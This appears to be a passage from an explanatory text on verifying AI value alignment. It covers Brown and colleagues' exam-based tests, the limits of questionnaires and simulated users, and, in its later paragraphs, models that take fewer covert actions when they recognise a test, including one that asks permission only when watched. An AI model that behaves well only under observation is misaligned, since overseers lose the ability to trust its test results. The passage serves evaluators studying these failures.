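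One such question compares a route to the goal across four ordinary squares with a route across two ordinary squares and one water square. Leaving out the goal, which both routes reach, a robot with weights of 5 for the goal, −0.1 for ordinary squares and −5 for water scores the routes −0.4 and −5.2. It prefers the dry route and passes, although each of its weights is a tenth of the person's. A robot that gives ordinary squares a weight of −1 and water a weight of 0 scores them −4 and −2 and fails. To pass, a robot must score the dry route strictly higher. If ties counted, a robot that gave everything zero weight would pass, even though it could do anything.

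If the tester can also build the test environments and read off the robot's entire policy in each, two environments are enough for every environment with the same situations and the same reward function, even if the available actions and their results differ. Brown and colleagues contrast this with Amin and Singh's procedure, which needs more environments as the number of situations grows. Amin and Singh were trying to recover the whole reward function, while an examiner needs only a yes or a no. (Each of the two "questions" is admittedly a large one, since a policy covers every situation.)

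The guarantee is weaker when the examiner has less access to the robot. An examiner who can only ask what the robot would do in a given square can never certify exact alignment, because the robot might act differently the next time. Brown and colleagues tested three ways of choosing which squares to ask about. The most accurate method chose squares along informative routes and was nearly perfect in small grid worlds.

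Most people can't write down their reward function. In a driving simulator, Brown and colleagues used a program that asked a person to compare pairs of manoeuvres, then turned her answers into an exam for robots. With a simulated person, one six-question exam based on 100 comparisons classified every robot correctly. In a pilot with real human answers, the exam was right 72 per cent of the time. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, so the exam is still far from reliable enough to certify a robot's values.

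Brown and colleagues regard shared features as their biggest assumption. They defend it by noting that features can be as complex as a neural network can learn, and that some robots can detect when their features fail to explain a person's behavior and ask for help. The assumption of rationality may be a more serious problem for language models. It implies that a robot's test answers and its later actions come from the same reward function, but a language model's stated values often don't match its choices.

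### When a good result is misleading

A questionnaire can test what a system knows about a user's values, but not how much weight it gives them. In the earlier choice between a shortcut and a permitted route, a system that gave the user's objections no weight (w = 0) could still answer every question about them correctly. A tester learns more by offering choices in which acting on the value lowers the system's chance of success. If the system is certain that the user would object and refuses the shortcut at the original odds, w must be at least 0.4. If it also refuses when the shortcut always works and the permitted route works one time in ten, w must be at least 0.9. The tester can measure how much the value counts by widening the gap between the two success rates until the system takes the shortcut.

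Testing on simulated people causes a different error. A learner that assumes people make noisy choices with b = 1 will do very well on simulated people who choose the same way, but the result doesn't show how well it will do on anyone else. Skalse and Abate cite work that found observable differences between human data and data generated from the standard assumptions. The drop from 100 to 72 per cent in the driving simulator may partly reflect such differences, although a pilot study can't establish that. Testers can reduce the problem by simulating people with a different model from the learner's and by including biases that the learner doesn't account for. Eventually they need to test with real people, as in the Minecraft assistant's user study.

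The third error arises when a system can recognise a test. In the anti-scheming experiments by Apollo Research and OpenAI, the models took fewer covert actions when they were more aware that they might be in a test. That weakens the usual statistics. If a system gets through 300 independent tests without a single violation, a tester can normally be 95 per cent confident that its true rate of violations is below about 1 per cent. But suppose it recognises some share of tests and always behaves well in those. Then

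highest plausible rate in real use = 1 per cent ÷ (1 − share of tests it recognises)

If the system recognises half of the tests, the limit rises to 2 per cent. If it recognises 90 per cent, the limit is 10 per cent, and at 99 per cent the 300 clean results are compatible with a violation every time. More tests of the same kind help only if the system fails to recognise some of them.

More realistic tests lower that share. Records of ordinary use avoid the problem, but they only reveal harm that has already happened. Testers can also study the effect by giving a model the same task with and without signs that it is a test. If the model's conduct changes, the tester still has to work out why. A model that deletes a file in an obvious simulation may have correctly judged that nobody would miss it. A model that asks permission only when somebody seems to be checking has learned when people object,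 but gives their objections no weight when it thinks nobody is checking.
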